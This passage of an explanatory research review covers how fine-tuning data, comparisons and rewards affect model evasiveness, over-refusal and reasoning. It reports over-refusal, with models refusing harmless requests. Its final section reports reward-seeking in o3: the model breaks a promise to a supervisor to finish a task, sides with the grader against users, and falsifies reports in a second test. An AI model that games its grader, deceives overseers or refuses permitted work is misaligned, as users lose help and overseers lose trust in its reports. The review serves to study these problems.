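The result also depends on the base model. When trained with 500 refusals and no prompts, Mistral-7B refused only 41% of the harmful requests, and Gemma-2-2B refused even fewer. An and colleagues see no substantial difference in unwarranted refusals between training with and without prompts. That is roughly true of Gemma-2-9B, but when Llama was trained on LIMA's answers and 500 refusals, it refused more than twice as many harmless requests if the prompts were left out. With Alpaca's answers, leaving out the prompts made it refuse fewer harmless requests. Pairing refusals with requests can evidently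 help a model learn the limits of a refusal policy, though not with every dataset.

An evasive answer in a training dataset can affect how a model replies to prompts quite unlike the one it was paired with. If the answers describe an assistant that avoids medical questions, the model may also avoid medical questions that appear nowhere in the data. It is therefore not enough for developers to check that the prompts are varied and sensible.

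Changing the model's weights may not even be necessary. In another test, An and colleagues gave a base model a prompt with a few example answers, including one refusal, but without the questions they answered. The model's responses got ratings similar to those it got when the questions were included. But the prompt also described a helpful and responsible assistant, so the model wasn't relying on the examples alone.

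### How much information does a style take?

Terms such as "knowledge" and "format" are vague, which makes the superficial alignment hypothesis hard to test. In February 2026, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a way to measure how much fine-tuning has to add. Their measure is the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score $\delta$ on a task $T$ when it has access to a model with weights $\theta$:

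$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P} \{ \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta \}$$

Under this version of the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one if it can use a pretrained model. The program's length includes any training examples, prompts or changes to the model's weights that it contains.

No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short ones that worked. With a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), the base model Olmo 3 32B solved 72.2% of a set of grade-school math problems. Without a program, none of the three base models they tested solved more than 29.6%. A 3,992-bit program raised a 7B model's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures word overlap.

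To save space, they used the model itself to compress the examples. If the model assigns probability $p$ to a text, storing that text takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so predictable text takes little space. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand needs about 10 bits.

This helps show the danger of poor examples, although the paper doesn't discuss it. In a program that makes a model reply "I can't help with that." to everything, the sentence takes only 184 bits, even without compression. Learning to evade selectively would take more, but probably not much, because evasive answers are short and predictable. The measure depends on how much information a behavior requires, not on whether the behavior is good.

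The main objection to the hypothesis is that performance on reasoning tasks keeps rising with more data, when a few examples should be enough to fully bring out an ability the model already had. Raghavendra and colleagues found this continued improvement in models of several sizes, and Lambert has made a similar argument.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the last few points of accuracy can require far more information than the first. In their results, Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% on the math problems with a program of about 151 kilobytes, roughly 275 times as long as the one that got it to 72.2%. Their largest programs didn't improve much on that score.

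The reply is fair, but it weakens the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be, or how high a score, for a skill to count as superficial. Without a threshold, it is hard to see what result could refute the hypothesis. Raghavendra and colleagues are still right that developers who want better reasoning should keep adding data.

Full post-training also raised the highest score any program reached. For the 3B model SmolLM3, that score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on the same kind of math problems. Post-training had included practice problems for that test, so some of the gain may be specific to it, but 24 points seems too much to come from a choice of format.

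### Copying an expert's plans

Yu, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models*, studied what happens when a weaker model copies an expert's way of working, which is not quite knowledge or style. Their models were agents that carried out office tasks, such as payroll audits, over many steps. An agent works inside a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools and other software that surround the model.

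The weaker model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, completed 29.2% of the tasks with a basic harness. The researchers then had another model improve the harness, keeping the changes that helped Qwen, which raised Qwen's success rate to 78.0%. The expert, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 93.6% with the same harness. So the researchers fine-tuned Qwen on records of Gemini's successful runs, mixed with some of its own.

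Qwen's success rate fell to 63.1%. It did worse on all seven tasks, and its score on payroll audits dropped from 81.7% to 51.9%.

Qwen had still learned something useful. The improved harness included instructions for the multi-step calculations that the tasks required. Qwen followed these in 30.8% of its runs before training and 76.1% afterwards, compared with 94.2% for Gemini. Yu and colleagues conclude that it acquired the expert's knowledge but also a planning style it couldn't sustain. In one payroll audit, it worked out the right answer but kept rechecking it until the run ended and never submitted it, which would have helped a user no more than a refusal.

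They also sorted the failed runs by cause. Planning defects rose from 1.1% of failures to 14.6%, while missing knowledge fell from 46.2% to 44.5%. But there were more failures after training. If these shares apply to all failed runs, missing knowledge caused failure in about 10% of runs before training and 16% after, while planning defects rose from about 0.2% of runs to 5%. The planning explanation is plausible, but it accounts for only about a third of the decline in performance.

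The same training method helped Qwen with the basic harness, raising its success rate from 29.2% to 35.5%. Planning defects increased there too, but Qwen had much more to gain from the expert's knowledge. The improved harness already gave Qwen instructions that suited how it worked, and imitation disrupted that fit. Gemma 4, a second weak model, also got worse on the one task tested, falling from 55.6% to 41.1%.

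An excellent demonstration can therefore be a poor reference answer for a particular model. Gemini's plans suited a model that could carry them out, just as "I don't know" can be right for one model and evasive for another.

Yu and colleagues had more success when Gemini corrected single steps. They found the step where each of Qwen's own failed runs went wrong and had Gemini rewrite only that step. After training on these corrections, Qwen completed 79.7% of the tasks, and planning defects stayed at 1.8% of failures. The improvement over 78.0% could be chance, but the method clearly avoided the damage. Ren and colleagues found something similar in mathematics, where minimal corrections to a model's own solutions worked about as well as GPT-4's solutions.

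### Can examples teach the reasons behind an answer?

If a model learned why an expert rechecks an answer, it might also learn when to stop rechecking. Developers have the same hope for helpfulness in general. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, and organized it around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

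According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI has been exploring new training methods to help its models learn the values in its Model Spec, and it plans to share results later. It acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. When it presented the original version in *Introducing the Model Spec*, OpenAI already planned to explore how far its models could learn directly from the document.

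The simplest method would be to put the reasons into the reference answers. This helps somewhat, since Kim and Kim's models refused fewer harmless requests after training on reasons instead of stock refusals. But the models hadn't necessarily learned to decide by those reasons. Putting "Thank you for asking!" in front of the same reasons made Llama refuse many more harmless requests, though a polite opening shouldn't affect a decision based on the reasons.

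The *STAR-1* dataset includes explicit reasoning about a safety policy, but models trained on it still refused many harmless prompts. They refused fewer once the developers added harmless requests to the training data, so the reasoning didn't remove the need for examples of both harmful and harmless requests.

Some evidence suggests that a broader explanation helps. Teaching helpful-only models a consistent character reduced their harmful responses to innocent questions but didn't stop them from going along with users' delusions.

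Many different reasons can fit the same examples. Suppose one model follows the rule "never help anyone harm an animal" and another follows "prevent needless suffering". Both refuse to help someone torture a cat, and both explain how to bake bread. They would have the same loss on a thousand examples of these two kinds. A question about getting rid of mice would separate them, because only the second rule allows an answer that recommends traps.

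In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that in many of the Spec's new examples, several considerations all favor the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This matters even more in training data, where the model has to infer the reason for an answer from the examples.

To test whether a model has learned a reason, researchers would need new cases where the reason and the familiar pattern lead to different answers. They could train one model on answers that recommend snap traps over glue traps for mice and explain that glue traps cause prolonged suffering. They could train a second model on the same recommendations with equally long explanations about something else, such as cost, and then ask both models about rats, moles and a neighbor's cat. A model that had learned to avoid needless suffering would help with the rats and moles,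 but would suggest only ways to keep the cat out of the garden.

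## Can comparisons or rewards undo what poor answers taught?

Most assistants go through preference tuning or RL after SFT, so a habit copied from poor reference answers isn't necessarily permanent. Both methods use information about which of several answers is better, which a reference answer can't provide.

### Learning from two weak answers

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can improve by comparing answers that are all worse than its own. The researchers started from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored several models' answers to each prompt. They removed answers from models about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better, which left answers from older models such as Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 33B. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two ways, with SFT on the better answer in each pair and with DPO on both answers.

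Before training, the model had a win rate of 24.9% on AlpacaEval 2. SFT cut this to 8.9%, while DPO raised it to 26.3%. The average over eight benchmarks fell from 63.9 to 56.1 with SFT and rose to 64.5 with DPO. A 3B model showed the same pattern.

The gains from DPO are much smaller than the damage from SFT. The supervision also wasn't entirely weak, because GPT-4 had picked the better answer in each pair. In a later experiment, Geng and colleagues used no judge. They paired answers from Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and always treated the larger model's answer as the better one. Training on these pairs raised the average score of Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the Tülu 3 model before preference tuning, from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, in which GPT-4o picked among answers from much larger models, raised it to 63.0.

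The researchers read some of the Qwen pairs and found factual questions on which the 3B model's answer was better because it gave more detail. Training on such pairs might make a model's answers less shallow, but the study didn't measure this.

In the first experiment, SFT and DPO started from the same undamaged model, so the result shows that comparisons can avoid the harm of copying weak answers, but not that they can undo it.

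Geng and colleagues also ran a test that measured an answer's quality only by its number of bold sections. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote all the training answers itself, with instructions to include an exact number of sections. The table shows the average number it wrote after training when a prompt asked for bold sections without saying how many.

| Training | Copied or preferred answer | Rejected answer | Sections written |
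|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 sections | | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 sections | | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 sections | | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 2 sections | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 sections | 3 sections | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 3 sections | 6.1 |

Training the model to copy three-section answers lowered its average toward three sections. Training it to prefer three sections to two raised the average to 81.1, although no answer in those pairs had more than three. The last two rows show that DPO doesn't add sections by itself. The 24.6 is odd, since a model that perfectly copied nine-section answers would average nine, but a few answers with far too many sections could have raised the average.

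### Why a difference carries information

SFT on a three-section answer makes three sections more likely, whether the model usually writes two or six. A pair tells the model which way to move from wherever it is. A simple preference loss for a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$ is

$$L(\theta) = -\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\right]$$

DPO's loss is more complicated, but it also rewards the model for widening the gap between the two answers.

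Suppose a comparison pairs two shallow answers to the mouse question, with "Use traps along the walls" chosen and "Use traps" rejected. Both start with the same two words, so the log-probabilities of those words cancel. Training on the remaining difference raises the probability of "along" after "Use traps" and lowers the probability of stopping there, which is the opposite of what SFT on "Use traps" did.

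The same cancellation limits which habits a pair of answers can correct. If both answers begin with "I'm sorry, but", the loss does nothing to make this opening less likely. To unlearn a habit, the model needs pairs in which the rejected answer has the habit and the chosen one doesn't.

Geng and colleagues proved a version of their claim for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. A student learns to prefer the labels of one teacher, $\theta_c$, to those of a less accurate one, $\theta_r$. Each model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to the true direction $\theta^*$. On average, training moves the student along

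$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

The component of this difference along $\theta^*$ is the cosine of the first teacher's angle to $\theta^*$ minus the cosine of the second's. For teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, the cosines are 0.59 and 0.31, so the component is 0.28. It is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate than the second, even if both are less accurate than the student.

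The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors, which do the most harm when they line up with the student's own. Random errors rarely line up in a space with many dimensions. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with random errors help a student that is 80% accurate. But language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors probably line up more often than random ones do. The proof also requires training to stop before the student fits the teachers' errors.

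The overshoot to 81.1 sections has a related cause. The SFT loss is lowest when the model matches its data, so training on three-section answers doesn't push the model past three. The preference loss has no such minimum and keeps falling as the gap between preferred and rejected answers widens. DPO is supposed to limit this by measuring changes relative to the starting model, but here the limit was evidently too weak. In one published example, the trained model made nearly every word its own bold section.

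This was a great success when measured by the number of sections, which should worry anyone who plans to use comparison pairs to train away evasiveness. If the pairs always favor the less cautious answer, the model may learn to state guesses as facts or to help with harmful requests. The pairs would need to include cases where a hedge or refusal is the better answer.

### Differences nobody intended

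A model trained on pairs of answers learns every consistent difference between the preferred and rejected answers, including ones the developer never thought about. Tülu's average score for resisting jailbreaks fell from 90.1 to 74.7 after training on the Qwen pairs, and to 79.1 after training on the original Tülu 3 preference data. Geng and colleagues suspect that the larger drop came from the Qwen models, because the 3B model, which wrote the preferred answers, is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, which wrote the rejected ones.

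Training on better answers doesn't always improve a model either. The researchers made 21 preference datasets by pairing Qwen models of different sizes. A larger gap in quality generally helped, up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Only two datasets made Tülu worse, and both took their chosen answers from the largest model (72B) and their rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model. During training, the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell. Since even the rejected answers were much better than Tülu's own, the researchers think the model was learning to avoid good behavior.

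### Rewards after corrupted examples

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, damaged a model and then tried to repair it. They used a program to insert errors, such as multiplying instead of dividing or leaving out a step, into solutions to grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. The program usually carried each error through to the final answer. They varied the type and position of the error, the share of corrupted solutions, and whether the reasoning, the final answer or both were wrong. This made 361 versions of the data, including one clean set, and they fine-tuned the base model OLMo-2-1B on each.

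They then trained each model with GRPO, a common form of RL. The model tries each problem eight times, and a program checks the final answers. With a reward $r_i$ of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the usual formula gives attempt $i$ a score of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If two of eight attempts at a problem are correct, each correct attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, each scores zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

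The table shows accuracy on new problems. A problem counts as solved if either of two attempts is correct.

| Data for SFT | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|
| Clean solutions | 43.61% | 60.71% |
| Corrupted solutions only | 13.80% | About 60% |
| Eight correct three-line examples | | 60.93% |
| Eight wrong three-line examples | | 69.30% |
| No SFT | | 35.00% |

RL brought the models to about 60% at every level of corruption. The largest deficit of any corrupted version relative to the clean one fell from 43.57 percentage points before RL to 1.83 afterwards.

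The three-line examples are simple sums in the right layout. One of the wrong ones gives 26 as the answer to 655 + 115. The researchers conclude that SFT mainly teaches the form of a solution and RL the reasoning, which is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis. Part of the benefit of SFT may come from the grading, because the program accepted only final answers in a set format, so a model without SFT could solve a problem correctly and still be marked wrong. With 32 attempts per problem instead of two, the model trained with RL alone solved 80.1%, and no other starting point beat it by 10 points or more.

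Wrong sums have no obvious advantage over correct ones as training data, so the gap between 69.30% and 60.93% suggests that results vary considerably from run to run. Still, nearly all the models that started from 8 to 256 short examples beat every model that started from full solutions.

This is good evidence that RL can repair the effects of bad reference answers, at least for a 1B model doing arithmetic that a program can check. But the repair needed reliable information that the corrupted solutions lacked, which the RL stage got from the correct final answers to 7,473 problems. The accuracy figures also don't measure whether the steps leading to a correct answer were sound.

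Each of the three-line examples contains only one line of reasoning, yet after RL the models could solve problems that take several steps. So RL may be able to undo a shallow habit when a deeper answer earns more reward.

### When copying exceeds its source

A model can sometimes do better than the answers it copies without any comparisons or rewards. Suppose three writers each answer 70% of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. The chance that at least two of them are right about a given question is

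$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

With 11 writers, the majority is right 92% of the time. A model that learns from all of them and uses greedy decoding gives the most common answer, so it can beat each writer. With sampling, it would be right only 70% of the time.

Voting can't remove a habit that all the writers share. If every writer answers medical questions with "Consult a professional", adding more writers won't make the winning answer less evasive. An evasion can win even when only a minority of writers give it, as "I don't know" did with early chatbots.

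Real datasets usually have one answer per question, so the model has to average over similar questions. Errors then cancel only if the model can't find a pattern that predicts them. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) describes theoretical work in which a student model inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. In that case, the student would inherit stock evasions, which are among the easiest errors to represent.

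Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this kind of learning on a large scale at OpenAI. They trained small models on correct labels, had them label new examples, and fine-tuned much larger models on those labels, mistakes included. To see how much of its potential a large model reached, they calculated the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

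The ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct labels. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1.

The students beat their supervisors in almost every setting. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. Results for chess puzzles were mixed, and students recovered almost nothing when the supervisor was very weak. The task closest to helpfulness was predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer, and there the students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

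The students also copied mistakes. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor only as often as the supervisor was right, but the real students often agreed more than that. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, accuracy on the preference task rose early in training and then fell, even before the student had seen all the data once. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) found a similar pattern in a mathematical model of image-like data. When data are plentiful, the student corrects wrong labels early on, but training too long can reverse the gain.

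Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, possibly because a small model's mistakes are hard for another model to imitate. Burns and colleagues warn that human mistakes may be easier to imitate, since pretraining data contains so much human writing. This applies especially to evasion, because that data includes many polite refusals and vague replies.

One of their remedies lets the student partly trust itself. The training target becomes

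$$(1-\alpha)\,(\text{supervisor's label}) + \alpha\,(\text{student's own answer})$$

If the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true, the student predicts that it is true, and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, training on such targets raised the typical PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method works only if the student's own answers are reliable. If a model has already learned to evade, the method could strengthen the evasion.

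Later studies tried to discard the harmful labels. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B Instruct answer each math question ten times and kept the questions on which its answers mostly agreed. Llama 3 70B scored 75.20% on GSM8K after training on the unfiltered answers and 80.28% with the filtered ones. The filter mostly removed hard questions, so the researchers had the improved 70B model answer those and kept the answers it gave consistently. Adding these to the training data raised the score to 81.50%, slightly above the ceiling.

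Agreement among a model's answers to the same question is a useful sign of correctness in arithmetic, where wrong answers tend to differ. It would be a very poor filter for evasive answers, because a model with a stock refusal may give it every time.

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, instead trained the strong model to predict whether it knows the answer to a question. When it probably did, they replaced the weak label with the model's own answer. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen-14B with the much smaller GPT-2 as its supervisor.

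| | Science questions (SciQ) | Yes/no reading questions (BoolQ) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64.70% | 64.91% |
| Qwen-14B, all labels from GPT-2 | 77.90% | 65.89% |
| Qwen-14B, selected labels | 83.30% | 68.64% |
| Qwen-14B, correct labels | 93.40% | 89.91% |

Selecting labels helped on both tasks, but on the reading questions the student stayed far below its ceiling.

How much a student model gains also depends on what knowledge it has that its supervisor lacks, so it gains less from a supervisor that makes the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses this complementary knowledge to explain how a student with 60% accuracy could learn from a supervisor with 70% accuracy and reach 75%.

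### Which kinds of evasion can a program check?

The math experiment worked because a program could recognize a correct answer. For "I don't know" replies to factual questions, a program often can too. Suppose a model gets 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and $-c$ for a wrong answer. If it is right with probability $p$, answering beats abstaining when

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

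With $c = 1$, the model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. With $c = 9$, it should answer only if it is at least 90% sure. With $c = 0$, abstaining never scores better than guessing, so the model learns to guess. This kind of RL could probably fix unnecessary abstention where correct answers are available, but the developer would have to decide how bad a wrong answer is.

Refusals are harder to check, because a model can learn to avoid the usual refusal phrases and still not help. One such model thanked a user for asking about a cracked pipe and recommended a plumber.

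No simple program can tell whether advice about mice is evasive or shallow, so RL would need people or a model to judge it. Those judges can err, as Anthropic's early crowdworkers did when they rewarded evasiveness. Even with a good judge, RL can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes gives. If the model answers a question directly 1% of the time, eight attempts will include a direct answer only about 8% of the time. In the other 92%, all eight attempts are evasive and the judge has little to reward.

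Comparisons can avoid both problems, because the developer can write the pairs. Geng and colleagues suggest making weak data useful by corrupting existing answers. For example, a model could rewrite the good reply about traps, steel wool and sealed containers as a vague paragraph of the same length. Nobody would need to judge which version is better, and the model being trained wouldn't have to come up with the good one. The lengths should match, because otherwise the model could simply learn to write more.

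### Learning to please the grader

Training on scores can also teach a model to pursue the wrong goal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research studied this in OpenAI's o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They used copies of the model saved at different points in an RL run meant to improve its abilities, which included no safety training.

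A model that wants to help users and one that wants a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards helping users. To separate the two, the researchers made the grader and other people want different things. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on invented articles, memos and transcripts according to which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is

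$$R(\text{grader wants } f) - R(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

where $R$ is how often the model's code has feature $f$, and the users always want the reverse of what the grader wants. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. The documents described what each party wanted, without showing any AI acting on it, so the model couldn't just imitate the behavior.

During RL, the model increasingly sided with the grader against both users and OpenAI's leadership. Its choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

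Another test concerned honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without that tool. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

| Saved copy of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
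|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to the late copy's rate before it saw any documents, as if it had already assumed that the grader rewarded only finished tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) reports the same pattern in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

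To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained other models to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short coding tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. But they limit their claims to the kinds of coding tasks they tested. A finished assistant also goes through safety training, and RL on conversations might have a different effect.

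Rewards could replace an evasive habit with a less obvious one if the judge mistakes the look of a direct answer for directness. Suppose a model judge scoring replies for directness gives high marks to headings, numbered steps and a confident tone. A model trained on those scores might answer a question about getting rid of mice with five numbered steps on "assessing your situation" and never mention traps. Its directness score would still rise throughout training. According to Højmark and colleagues, training against this behavior may not help much, because the model might only update its beliefs about what the grader rewards.
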